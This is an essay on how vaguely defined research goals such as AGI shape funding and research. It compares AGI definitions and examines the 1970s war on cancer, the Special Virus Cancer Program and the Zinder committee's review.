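# How ill-defined grand goals steer research, and what this means for AI

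## What makes a research goal ill-defined

Governments, charities and companies fund much research because they want a particular outcome. This is mission-driven research, as opposed to research they fund for its general scientific promise. Some of the goals are easy to check. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced that Americans would go to the Moon within the decade, and when two astronauts landed there in July 1969, it was clear that the goal had been met.

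Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is so loosely defined that informed people disagree about whether it already exists. The term roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether its new model qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Two weeks later, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has not yet arrived by others.

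A research goal is ill-defined if informed people would disagree about whether anyone had reached it. A well-specified milestone is precise enough that independent judges could tell whether someone had met it. How precisely a goal is worded could plausibly affect how much money a program raises and who gets it, which approaches its managers favor, what they measure, who declares success and, especially for AI, how much anyone spends on safety. The wording could also matter very little, if good researchers ignore it and work on the next tractable problem.

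### Test, route and partial progress

People who call a goal vague may mean different things. They may mean that nobody has agreed on how to test whether it has been achieved. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the strictest version of such a test when they called a problem well-defined if it is possible to test mechanically whether a proposed answer is valid. Few large research goals meet that standard, but it is usually enough that any reasonable panel of judges would reach the same verdict.

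Or they may mean that nobody knows how to reach the goal. McCarthy and colleagues pointed out that anyone with a well-defined problem can try all the possible answers in order, but that this is inefficient. So people can have a perfect test for an answer and still lack a practical way to find one.

Finally, people call a goal ill-defined when nobody can recognize partial progress toward it. A thief trying every combination on a safe has a perfect test and a known procedure, but can't tell from a failed attempt how close the right combination is. Program managers care about partial progress because they have to decide every year or so whether to continue a project.

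| Goal | Agreed test of completion? | Known route at the start? | Recognizable partial progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | Yes | In outline: people had already orbited the Earth | Yes: docking in orbit, a flight around the Moon |
| Human genome sequence | Yes, given a required coverage and error rate | No: existing methods could not scale | Yes: length of sequence, cost per unit of it |
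| Cure for cancer | No: cancer is many diseases and "cure" has several meanings | No | Yes, for particular cancers: survival and death rates |
| Simulated human brain | Disputed: how much detail, and which behavior must match? | No | Disputed: a bigger simulation may be no closer |
| AGI | No: rival definitions | Disputed | Disputed: test scores rise, but people disagree about what they measure |

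Researchers often have a clear goal without a known method, or make progress without a clear goal. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer at the chip company AMD, argued in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) that because AGI is so poorly defined, there is neither a roadmap for reaching it nor a reliable way to identify it. The lack of a reliable way to identify AGI follows from the poor definition, but the lack of a roadmap doesn't quite follow. The planners of the genome project had a precise target and no workable method, while AI developers have made language models far more capable since 2023 without settling what AGI is.

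The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization founded by Manhattan Project physicists, uses a coarser division in *The Science of Moonshots* (2026). It holds that successful moonshots, such as Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project, combine a goal anyone can clearly define with a clear method. It adds that someone needs the authority to make bets and must answer for a defined endpoint, that the structure must not punish failure, and that the program should be able to stay on course if it loses its director. It also wants each program to include research evaluation specialists from the start.

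The federation's example of failure is the Human Brain Project, which it says had a clear goal (to simulate the entire human brain on a computer) but an unclear method. Critics called the goal itself ill-defined, and they have the stronger case if "clear" means checkable. The goal is easy to state, but it doesn't specify whether the simulation should stop at the wiring between cells or go down to individual molecules, or what it would have to do to count as a human brain.

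The "clear method" condition has a problem too. The genome project also started without the technology it needed, and many researchers criticized it for that. The federation replies that the project made better sequencing its first objective, and that a moonshot succeeds when a field is close to an advance that a large investment can bring about. That seems right, but it is much easier to tell afterwards that a field was close. The examples are also mostly famous successes, and the federation concedes that evidence on moonshots specifically is limited.

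Its own suggestions for future moonshots show how easy it is to set an unclear goal. A zero-emission passenger flight from Washington to London within ten years has an obvious test. Increasing healthspan by 5 percent has one only after someone decides how to measure healthspan. Making all federally funded science "AI legible" has almost no test, because the result depends heavily on which AI is used and what counts as reading.

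### The aim of general intelligence since 1955

Researchers had this aim about four decades before it got its name. McCarthy and colleagues proposed a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve kinds of problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these within the summer. The same proposal contains their definition of a well-defined problem, under a heading about the efficiency of calculation, but it includes no comparable test for intelligence.

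Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers, still described the goal in broad terms in 1970. He thought machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and have a fight, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024).

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article about military technologies. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's article, coined the phrase again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which Legg co-wrote, describes this second coinage.

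The computer scientists who took up the term thought too many people in their field were building systems for single tasks, such as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that had just beaten Garry Kasparov. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that the term was an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, took it as an insult to everybody else's work. She notes that some of the supposedly narrow projects, such as game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

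Since then, some people have made the definition less demanding and others have made it more so. Robots lagged behind software, so most people in the field dropped physical tasks and kept what a person could do at a computer. More recently, some have kept only most of the economically valuable part of that, as Science News reported. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or a machine with consciousness. He dates AGI to the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Using one term for all of these creates what *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls an "illusion of consensus".

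### Three definitions that differ in kind

The most exact definition is mathematical. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal idea, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned each part of it into a formula. An agent (written π) sends actions to an environment (μ), and the environment sends back observations and a numerical reward. The agent's success in that environment, V, is the total reward it can expect, with a ceiling of 1. The "wide range" is the set E of every environment that a computer could simulate, subject to that ceiling. This set is infinite, so the environments cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter weighted each one by its simplicity:

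$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so the measure gives it little weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that just keeps a table of which actions led to reward.

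Nobody can compute the score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and present their formula as a definition, leaving practical tests for later. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly and tries to develop a usable version. Legg and Hutter justified the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects that justification. A more basic problem for a research program is that the measure doesn't specify what score would count as AGI. Legg and Hutter did not know what a human would score, and suspected that some learning algorithms might score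 higher.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economists have data on work and wages that could help test this, but someone must first decide which humans count and whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations. Someone must also pick a year, because the market value of a task tends to fall once machines do it cheaply. The definition also leaves open whether physical work counts. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) infers from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that the company did not intend to include it. The paper also objects that some abilities associated with intelligence have no clear price, and that showing economic value seems to require deployment, which law or custom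 may block for reasons unrelated to ability.

Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine earlier definitions and replaced the single finish line with a grid. One side of the grid is breadth: a system is either narrow or general, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other side is performance. Above "No AI" come five levels:

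- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" classed ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI". It said that "Competent AGI" best matched many earlier ideas of AGI, and that OpenAI's definition was closer to "Exceptional AGI".

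The grid lets people state their disagreements precisely, but it doesn't settle them. Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). They leave open which tasks count, and guess only that a system must pass a very high share of them, probably less than 100 percent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticized treating breadth as all-or-nothing and proposed five degrees instead.

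Even within Google DeepMind, the comparison group has changed. Morris and colleagues rank a system against adults who have the skill in question. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, propose comparing it with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They also propose a profile across ten mental faculties instead of a level. A system that writes better than half of that sample could easily write worse than half of skilled writers.

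### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a company trains a system on the records of every desk job in the economy. Without supervision, it does nearly all of that work better than 99 in 100 of the professionals who do it. But however long it practices, it cannot learn anything new, such as a card game invented last week or a job that did not exist during its training.

This system is probably AGI by OpenAI's definition, as long as desk work makes up most economically valuable work. It might if we measure by wages in a rich country, but probably doesn't if we measure by hours worked worldwide. The system's place on the grid depends on how a judge treats its inability to learn new skills. Morris and colleagues call learning new skills essential to generality, so a strict judge would classify the system as a large bundle of narrow ones. But they also require a given performance only on "most"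 tasks and leave open whether any task is compulsory, so a lenient judge could rate it "Exceptional AGI". The system would score low on Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives nearly all the weight to environments with short descriptions. A system that cannot adapt earns little in those environments, and the jobs this one does so well are complicated enough to add almost nothing to its score.

The judges in this example agree on every fact about what the system can do. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) ran a similar exercise on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was reconstructed from a recurring argument in the debates of 2023 to 2025 and not attributed to any one person. Only a definition based on task performance could certify it. Definitions based on human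 psychological testing, or on how efficiently a system picks up unfamiliar skills, did not. The economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labor on a broad scale. One person chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for the systems of late 2026.

The disagreement arises only when a system is better at some tasks than others. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything, including learning, would satisfy both OpenAI's definition and the top level of the grid. The two can conflict over systems built before then, while people have to make decisions about funding and safety.

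When researchers cannot measure a goal directly, they use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Benchmark scores are the usual proxy for general intelligence. Whether they are a good one is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Legg and Hutter use randomness to illustrate the risk of relying on a proxy. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They advised defining the ideal as cleanly as possible and continuing to improve the tests. That works for mathematicians because they agree on the ideal, but a researcher who doubts an AGI benchmark has no agreed definition to check it against.

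### What it takes to judge a program

Evaluators of a mission-driven program need to know its original goal, preferably as its founders worded it at the start. If the goal is ill-defined, managers can restate it after the results are in. Evaluators also need to know the program's results, including spillovers, which are useful results outside the stated goal. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, without producing its intended simulation, but with what the Federation of American Scientists calls significant advances in neuroscience.

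A billion euros spent on capable scientists will nearly always produce something, so the credit a program deserves for its spillovers depends on what the same money and people would have produced in other work. If a program yields 40 useful findings and ordinary grants of the same total would have yielded 35, the program added 5. If ordinary grants would have yielded 50, the field ended up with 10 fewer, though the program's final report could look just as impressive.

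Evaluations usually don't show what would have happened without the program, mostly because a large program happens only once. We can't observe what the United States would have achieved if it had pursued something other than Apollo in the 1960s. Comparing a big program with neighboring fields is also unreliable, because it hires people away from those fields, so they look weaker partly because of the program. Some benefits take decades to appear. The agencies that pay for evaluations have often paid for the program too, so they have little reason to look for evidence that ordinary grants would have done as well.

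Small grants are easier to evaluate. Evaluators can compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, or persuade a funder to choose among good proposals by lottery. Either method can estimate what one more grant achieves, but neither is much use for evaluating a national mission. The federation's proposal to put research evaluators inside such programs would improve the record of aims and results, but it would provide a counterfactual only if the managers also let the evaluators randomize some of the spending.

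## The war on cancer and the search for cancer viruses

President Richard Nixon began the "war on cancer" by signing the National Cancer Act on December 23, 1971. Congress raised the budget of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the main federal funder of cancer research, from $233 million in fiscal 1971 to $815 million in fiscal 1977. The campaigners behind the act had asked for a cure, but nobody had said how many varieties of cancer it had to cover. *Cancer Crusade*, a history of the act, counts nearly a hundred (Rettig, 1977).

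When a research program's budget is growing, its managers can start new projects without closing old ones, so they rarely have to decide which are failing. If the program's goal is also vague, almost any project on the right subject counts as progress, and the managers can justify next year's budget by pointing to this year's contracts and papers. In 1974, an outside committee concluded that something like this had happened in the Special Virus Cancer Program, one of NCI's largest efforts.

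### Where the 1976 deadline came from

Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research money for decades, organized the campaign. Federal funding for such research began to grow more slowly in fiscal 1968, and she wanted to restore the earlier growth. Rettig credits a 1968 book by Solomon Garb, a physician, with helping her settle on a plan to make a cure for cancer a national goal, on the model of the space program.

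On December 9, 1969, the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which Lasker, Garb and others had formed that year, ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* telling Nixon that he could cure cancer. The advertisement said that drugs could already cure 4 of about 200 types, and asked, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" An undated memo among Lasker's papers, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, proposes the same date, 1976, and says in parentheses that cancer is really a group of diseases.

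The date reached Congress in March 1970, when Senator Ralph Yarborough proposed a panel of consultants and told the Senate that it would recommend how to cure the major forms of cancer by 1976. The panel's formal instructions were looser. According to the Cancer History Project's *Report of the National Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer*, it was to find ways to succeed "at the earliest possible time". But in the House, at the request of Lasker's lobbyist, Representative John Rooney introduced a resolution that called the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Both chambers adopted it unanimously that summer. Such a resolution expresses the opinion of Congress but has no legal force. Rettig writes that everyone could benefit from it without anyone having to take responsibility for it, and he found no one in Congress, NCI, the American Cancer Society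 or the wider scientific community who called the date preposterous at the time.

The law that followed, *The National Cancer Act of 1971*, set no date for a cure. The 1976 deadline appeared in the campaign and in a nonbinding resolution. Nixon had warned in May 1971, in *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, of a wait "of unknown and possibly anguishing duration". In the act, the U.S. Congress found only that new scientific leads "may significantly advance the time" when doctors could prevent and treat cancer better. The act required NCI's director to coordinate an expanded research program and to report each year on its progress, with a plan for the next five years. NCI could have carried out these duties without preventing any deaths. The act also authorized fifteen new cancer centers and up to $1.5 billion over three years for research and other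 work. It let the director send a budget request straight to the president, and the institute's parent agencies could comment on the request but not change it.

The panel of consultants often made one claim that independent judges could have tested: half of cancer patients, instead of a third, could survive for five years if every patient had access to the best existing diagnosis and treatment. Congress left that figure out of the act.

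To meet the act's planning requirement, about 250 scientists in forty panels helped NCI write seven volumes of objectives and approaches under the general aim of reducing cancer's incidence, harm and death toll. Rettig concludes that the plan helped NCI explain itself to Congress but did little to govern its daily work. Benno Schmidt, the investor who had led the consultants, went on to chair the panel that monitored the program for the president. In the report of the President's Cancer Panel (1976), he wrote that peer review of scientists' own proposals almost entirely determined what research was done, and that 52 percent of the year's budget, or $396 million, went to basic research. Schmidt had a reason to play the plan down, because he was answering scientists who complained of too much central direction, but Rettig had no such reason and reached a similar conclusion.

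The word "cure" seems to have had more effect on which fields got money. NCI's share of the research budget of its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), rose from about 20 percent in fiscal 1971 to 35 percent in fiscal 1976. Over the same years, the budget of the institute most closely tied to basic biology grew from $160 million to $187 million, which was a cut after inflation. The cancer program's supporters argued that nobody could prove the money would otherwise have gone to other fields.

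### A virus program run by contract

In the virus program, managers did try to direct the science. Researchers in the 1950s had found several viruses that caused leukemia and other cancers in mice. This raised hopes of a human cancer vaccine like the new polio vaccine, though nobody had yet shown that a virus caused any cancer in people. Robin Scheffler, a historian at MIT, compared the program to a moonshot aimed at a planet whose existence was still in dispute. He told the Cancer History Project that he had searched for the discovery that persuaded people to invest so heavily and could not find one.

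NCI launched the program in 1964 with $10 million, at first to look for leukemia viruses. Its managers borrowed planning methods from defense and space programs. Carl Baker, who directed the institute when the National Cancer Act passed, defends the program in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*. He describes the "Convergence Technique", which staff used to set objectives centrally and then fund work toward them by contract.

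The choice of contracts over grants mattered a great deal. Under a grant, a scientist proposes a question to study, and the government funds the work if other scientists rate the proposal highly. Under a contract, the government specifies the work and buys it. Contracts suit an agency that knows what it needs, such as a thousand vials of a particular virus, but they suit open-ended research less well because the buyer can't specify a discovery in advance.

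In *Special Virus Cancer Program* (1971), written for the journal *Science*, the science journalist Nicholas Wade put the program's budget at $36 million in fiscal 1971 and $49 million in fiscal 1972. Three branch chiefs controlled most of it. A working group reviewed the contracts in each part of the program. Of the nine members of the group that advised Robert Huebner, the best known of the chiefs, six held contracts from the program, two worked for NCI, and only one, Wallace Rowe of another federal institute, was independent. Members of one panel told Wade that an abstention counted with the majority and that they had to justify a no vote in writing, but not a yes vote. They often first saw the documents on the morning of the meeting.

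In the second half of 1971, three groups of contractors each announced a probable human cancer virus. Huebner's allies said the first was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cell culture. Their rivals said the second, which came from human cells grown in cats, was a cat virus. Wade noted that the program had not set minimum criteria for announcing a human cancer virus. Most of the critics he cited spoke anonymously, many because they feared losing their funds, so readers can't judge how representative they were.

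### What the Zinder committee found

In March 1973 NCI's advisory board asked a committee under Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University to review the program. Rowe was one of its nine members. The committee reported a year later, and The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* summarized its findings.

The program had distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, an average of about $320,000 each. NCI's separate virology grants provided $7 million for 100 projects, an average of $70,000 each. The scientists who reviewed contracts generally held large contracts themselves, and new reviewers tended to become contractors. Until June 1973, contractors were often among the reviewers of their own work. The committee also wrote that the program's targets "have become fuzzy since 1964" while its funds kept growing, so that it seemed to have become "an end in itself,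 its existence justifying its further existence".

The program probably spent the $42 million in fiscal 1972, as The Cancer Letter reports, although NCI's reply to the committee gives fiscal 1973. But the same reply matches the 131 contracts with papers that contractors published in fiscal 1972, and Wade counted 120 contracts in December 1971, halfway through that year. If the later date is right, the committee compared contracts from one year with grants from another, but a one-year difference could hardly explain a sixfold gap in spending.

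The committee supported the research itself. It thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers, called the case for intensive study well founded and considered the level of funding appropriate. But it criticized the program's aims and, separately, the way the program chose its contractors.

It criticized the program's aims for assuming that biologists already knew enough about tumor viruses to control the cancers those viruses caused, and could do so fairly soon. According to Rettig, it objected in particular to the goal of a vaccine. Scientists understood too little about how cancer starts for the success against polio to be a good guide.

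The committee attributed the low quality of some of the research partly to closed review and the almost automatic renewal of contracts. It was "quite sure" that the same money would have achieved much more if many more laboratories had competed for it. Good scientists outside the program had also been unable to get some of its laboratory materials.

Closed review seems to explain the weak science better than the vague target does. NIH grants had no common target, only open competition, and the committee wanted the virus program to become more like them. Contractors can also approve each other's work in a program with a clear target. But the vague target may explain why the problem lasted so long. A badly chosen rocket contractor is exposed when the rocket fails in public, but a badly chosen virus contractor could spend years producing papers about viruses, which a manager who wanted to renew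 the contract could count as progress.

The committee's remedies fit this reading, since nearly all of them concern review:

- End every existing contract within three years and let anyone compete for the new ones.
- Rebuild the working groups so that outsiders chair them and make up more than half of the members, most of them at first from outside the program.
- Let these groups see every proposal, help direct the program and reject work, and require staff to justify any decision to overrule them.
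- Stop NCI staff from writing contracts under which other organizations support the staff's own research.
- Keep the program together, and keep its supply of standard viruses, cells and animals. Keep its developmental research and screening too, since the committee thought this work necessary but believed that much of it could never win ordinary grants.

None of these sets a new target. The committee gave better-chosen reviewers the job of finding one.

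NCI answered in June 1974, in a statement that the Cancer History Project reproduces. It denied ever having expected a quick solution. It said its 131 contracts paid for whole teams, supporting 2,290 people, or about 17 per contract, who had produced 1,183 publications in a year. Fourteen reviewers voted on each proposal by secret ballot. NCI also argued that Congress had ordered it to find out whether viruses caused human cancer and to develop ways to prevent or control such cancers, and that only contracts gave it the authority to pursue a set objective. It rejected having outside scientists direct the program, because federal rules governed how it awarded contracts.

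This answer was fair on the size of the contracts but weak on drift. A count of publications shows that the program was busy, which the committee had not denied. NCI even conceded that the names of some parts of the program no longer matched their work. It did create an advisory committee of outside scientists and a new pool of 60 reviewers, with outsiders in the majority at every meeting. The advisory board's monitors were broadly satisfied by June 1975, and the program ended in 1978.

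### The discovery of oncogenes

The program never produced the general cancer vaccine its planners had hoped for. Its defenders point instead to its part in the discovery that cancer can start in a cell's own genes. That discovery is a spillover in the strict sense because it undermined the idea behind the program.

Huebner and his colleague George Todaro had proposed in 1969 that animals inherit cancer-causing genes, or oncogenes, that originally came from viruses. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, at the University of California, San Francisco, set out to test this with a virus that causes tumors in chickens. *Robert J. Huebner, M.D.* (Beeman, 2005) describes how their laboratory made a radioactive DNA copy of the virus's genes, then removed every part that matched a strain of the virus that could no longer cause tumors. This left a probe that would stick only to the cancer-causing gene.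 To their astonishment, it stuck to DNA from healthy chickens, and then to DNA from quail, turkeys, ducks and emus. The gene belonged to normal cells, and the virus had picked it up from them. Bishop and Varmus published the result in 1976 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1989.

The virus program had given Bishop a contract in June 1971, funded at $200,000, through the part Huebner ran. Bishop later thanked Huebner for "vital support at a crucial time". But the laboratory also had substantial NIH grants and money from the American Cancer Society, so it might well have made the discovery without the contract.

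In *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, Scheffler and Aviles (2022) argue more broadly that the search for a vaccine forced NCI to build a national network of laboratories and materials for studying tumor viruses, and that this work led directly to the oncogene theory replacing the viral theory. Scheffler thinks scientists would otherwise have taken much longer to link these viruses to the genetics of cancer. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, wrote in 1982 that the public was wrong to think the program a failure. His opinion carries some weight because he was one of the harshest critics of NCI's planning in the 1970s. Baker adds that the same tools and expertise later helped researchers identify the virus that causes AIDS.

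These accounts make a good case that the program contributed. They don't show that it contributed more than $42 million a year in competitive grants would have, and several of the virologists Wade interviewed believed that grants had produced most of the important discoveries in their field. The strongest argument for the program is that it supplied shared materials. Baker writes that in the early years scientists could not get enough good-quality viruses, cell lines and animals elsewhere, and the Zinder committee criticized the program but wanted it to keep supplying them.

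The oncogene work also complicates the case against vague goals. Bishop's contract was for studying how certain viral enzymes help turn cells cancerous, which was only distantly related to making a vaccine. Managers who held every contractor to the vaccine goal might have refused to fund it. The vagueness that let mediocre contracts survive may have protected this one too.

### Prevention and the death rate

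The virus program could have led to prevention through a vaccine, but critics complained that NCI paid too little attention to tobacco and industrial chemicals, where it might have prevented cancers without understanding their biology. Rettig writes that NCI's program on cancer-causing chemicals got little attention before 1974 and that Congress barely discussed the subject in 1971. Few scientists studied these chemicals, so few lobbied for the research, and acting on the results could mean a fight with the chemical industry. Umberto Saffiotti, who headed the chemicals program, resigned in 1976, complaining that he had too few staff. His superiors blamed him for slow progress on faster tests.

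NCI answered that it spent more than $100 million a year on environmental causes, not counting viruses, which would be about 14 percent of its fiscal 1975 budget. The Cancer Letter (1975) reports that the director got this figure by asking his staff to go through all of NCI's programs and pick out the related ones, in order to answer the critics. With a goal as broad as conquering cancer, staff had a lot of room to decide what was related.

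Tobacco is a better example for the critics. In November 1973 NCI's advisory board passed a resolution naming smoking as a prime factor in the rise of lung cancer, and asked for publicity. The board sent the resolution to the White House, which lost or overlooked it. Four months later, neither the White House nor NCI had announced it.

Deaths did not fall by 1976. The death rate, adjusted for the aging of the population, had risen from 112 per 100,000 people in 1930 to 130 in 1968, and it kept rising until 1991. Federal statisticians now use a method that gives higher figures than Rettig's. By that method, the rate peaked at about 215 per 100,000 in 1991 and had fallen to about 142 by 2023, a drop of roughly a third. The American Cancer Society puts five-year survival at about 70 percent for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, well above the one in two that the consultants had hoped for.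 But survival is an unreliable measure of progress because it is counted from diagnosis. If doctors find a tumor two years earlier and the patient dies on the same day as they would have otherwise, measured survival still goes up by two years.

In *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975–2020*, Goddard and colleagues (2024) used statistical models to estimate how many deaths these efforts averted from five common cancers (lung, breast, colorectal, prostate and cervical). They estimated a total of 5.9 million, and attributed 80 percent of it to prevention and screening. Reduced smoking accounted for about 3.4 million of the deaths averted, and screening, which includes removing growths before they become cancerous, accounted for most of the rest of that 80 percent. Treatment accounted for the remaining 20 percent overall, but for about three-quarters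 of the breast cancer deaths averted.

Prevention, screening and treatment all drew on research, so research has no separate share in the estimate. Epidemiologists had linked cigarettes to lung cancer by 1950, two decades before the act, and the largest gain came from persuading people to act on that finding. The better treatments depended more on research that NCI funded after 1971. But the estimate compares what happened with a world without that prevention, screening or treatment, so we can't infer from it how many of those lives the act's extra money saved.

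## How the goal of general intelligence directs AI research

The National Cancer Institute could steer its virus research by awarding or refusing contracts, but nobody runs AI research as a whole. The goal of AGI can therefore steer the field only through thousands of separate decisions about what to study, fund and publish. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, sixteen researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits, think the goal steers those decisions badly. In their 2025 position paper, they urge AI researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's "north-star goal".

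### Six traps and three recommendations

The paper describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing worthwhile goals. According to the paper, AI research would have all six even if nobody talked about AGI, but talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

Three of the traps come from vagueness. The first is the "illusion of consensus" that a shared word creates. The second is "supercharging bad science", which happens because researchers who have not defined what they are looking for are hard to prove wrong and can decide after an experiment what it showed. For example, one group called a model's ability to link objects to their visual context evidence of "imagination", without asking whether it resembled human imagination. The third, "generality debt", means relying on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in machine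 learning, from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether its performance surprises people. Engineers can test a pump under its normal operating conditions, but they can't define such conditions for a system advertised for every environment.

The remaining traps concern who chooses the goal and why. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about what matters as purely technical. The paper puts Legg and Hutter's formula in this category because the social goals and values built into its definition of intelligence go unexamined. In a "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives. The paper's examples include OpenAI's economic definition of AGI and the pursuit of top benchmark scores. "Normalized exclusion" means choosing the goal without experts in other fields, researchers who can't afford the computing power, or the communities that will live with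 the technology.

The paper contains no new data, but it cites evidence that the underlying problems exist, such as the rapid growth in the computing power needed to train leading models, which few universities can match. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, also supports the complaint about bad science. Of the researchers surveyed, 75 percent agreed that a lack of rigor in evaluating AI systems was impeding research, and 8 percent disagreed (AAAI, 2025). But the claim that AGI makes these problems worse rests on argument, because the paper doesn't compare researchers who pursue AGI with similar ones who don't. The argument is convincing for the illusion of consensus, since experts do judge the same system differently. It is weaker for exclusion, because very large models cost too much for most universities whatever their developers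 call the goal.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations:

- State scientific, engineering and social goals specifically enough that outsiders can tell what a system is supposed to achieve.
- Pursue many goals by many routes, and spread computing power more evenly among them.
- Let more people help choose the goals, including users, data labelers and experts from other fields.

They also respond to the view that AGI is a good goal that only needs a better definition. They acknowledge that Morris and colleagues' grid makes some of the disagreements explicit, and that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they think people like AGI as a goal largely because it promises one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also doubt that any definition could remove the hype from words like "intelligence" and "general". They suggest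 that if the field must have a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

The substitute goal of benefiting people is at least as ill-defined as AGI. Informed people disagree about what benefits people, and often about whether a given technology has done so. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that established methods can test whether a product meets its users' needs, and that democratic procedures can handle the remaining disagreement. Those methods work for products but are much less useful for deciding which basic research to fund.

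### Why researchers crowd onto one approach

Spreading people over several approaches can be the right policy even if one approach is clearly better. The philosopher Kitcher (1990) explained why in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. He imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so every chemist who cares only about finding the structure uses X-rays. But in Kitcher's story only the models would have worked, so nobody finds the structure.

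In a neighboring country, the chemists just want to win a prize. Some of them notice that the X-ray method is crowded and switch to the worse method, where they would share the prize with fewer people. This community can do better than the high-minded one because self-interest leads its chemists to divide their work between the two methods.

In the simplest version of the model, an approach with n people succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is its chance with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose 100 researchers choose between approaches A and B, with these chances of success:

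$$P_A(n) = 0.8\,(1 - e^{-n/20}), \qquad P_B(n) = 0.4\,(1 - e^{-n/20})$$

Each approach reaches 63 percent of its full potential with 20 people and 95 percent with 60. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two approaches could not both succeed. Here they succeed or fail independently. The community fails only if both approaches fail, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − P_A)(1 − P_B).

| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
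|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 79.5% | 0% | 79.5% |
| 87 | 13 | 79.0% | 19.1% | 83.0% |
| 72 | 28 | 77.8% | 30.1% | 84.5% |
| 68 | 32 | 77.3% | 31.9% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 50 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 83.2% |

If everyone works on A, the community succeeds about 79 percent of the time. The last 28 people add less than two percentage points to A's chances. If they work on B instead, they have a 30 percent chance of succeeding in the 22 percent of cases where A fails, which adds almost seven points to the community's chances.

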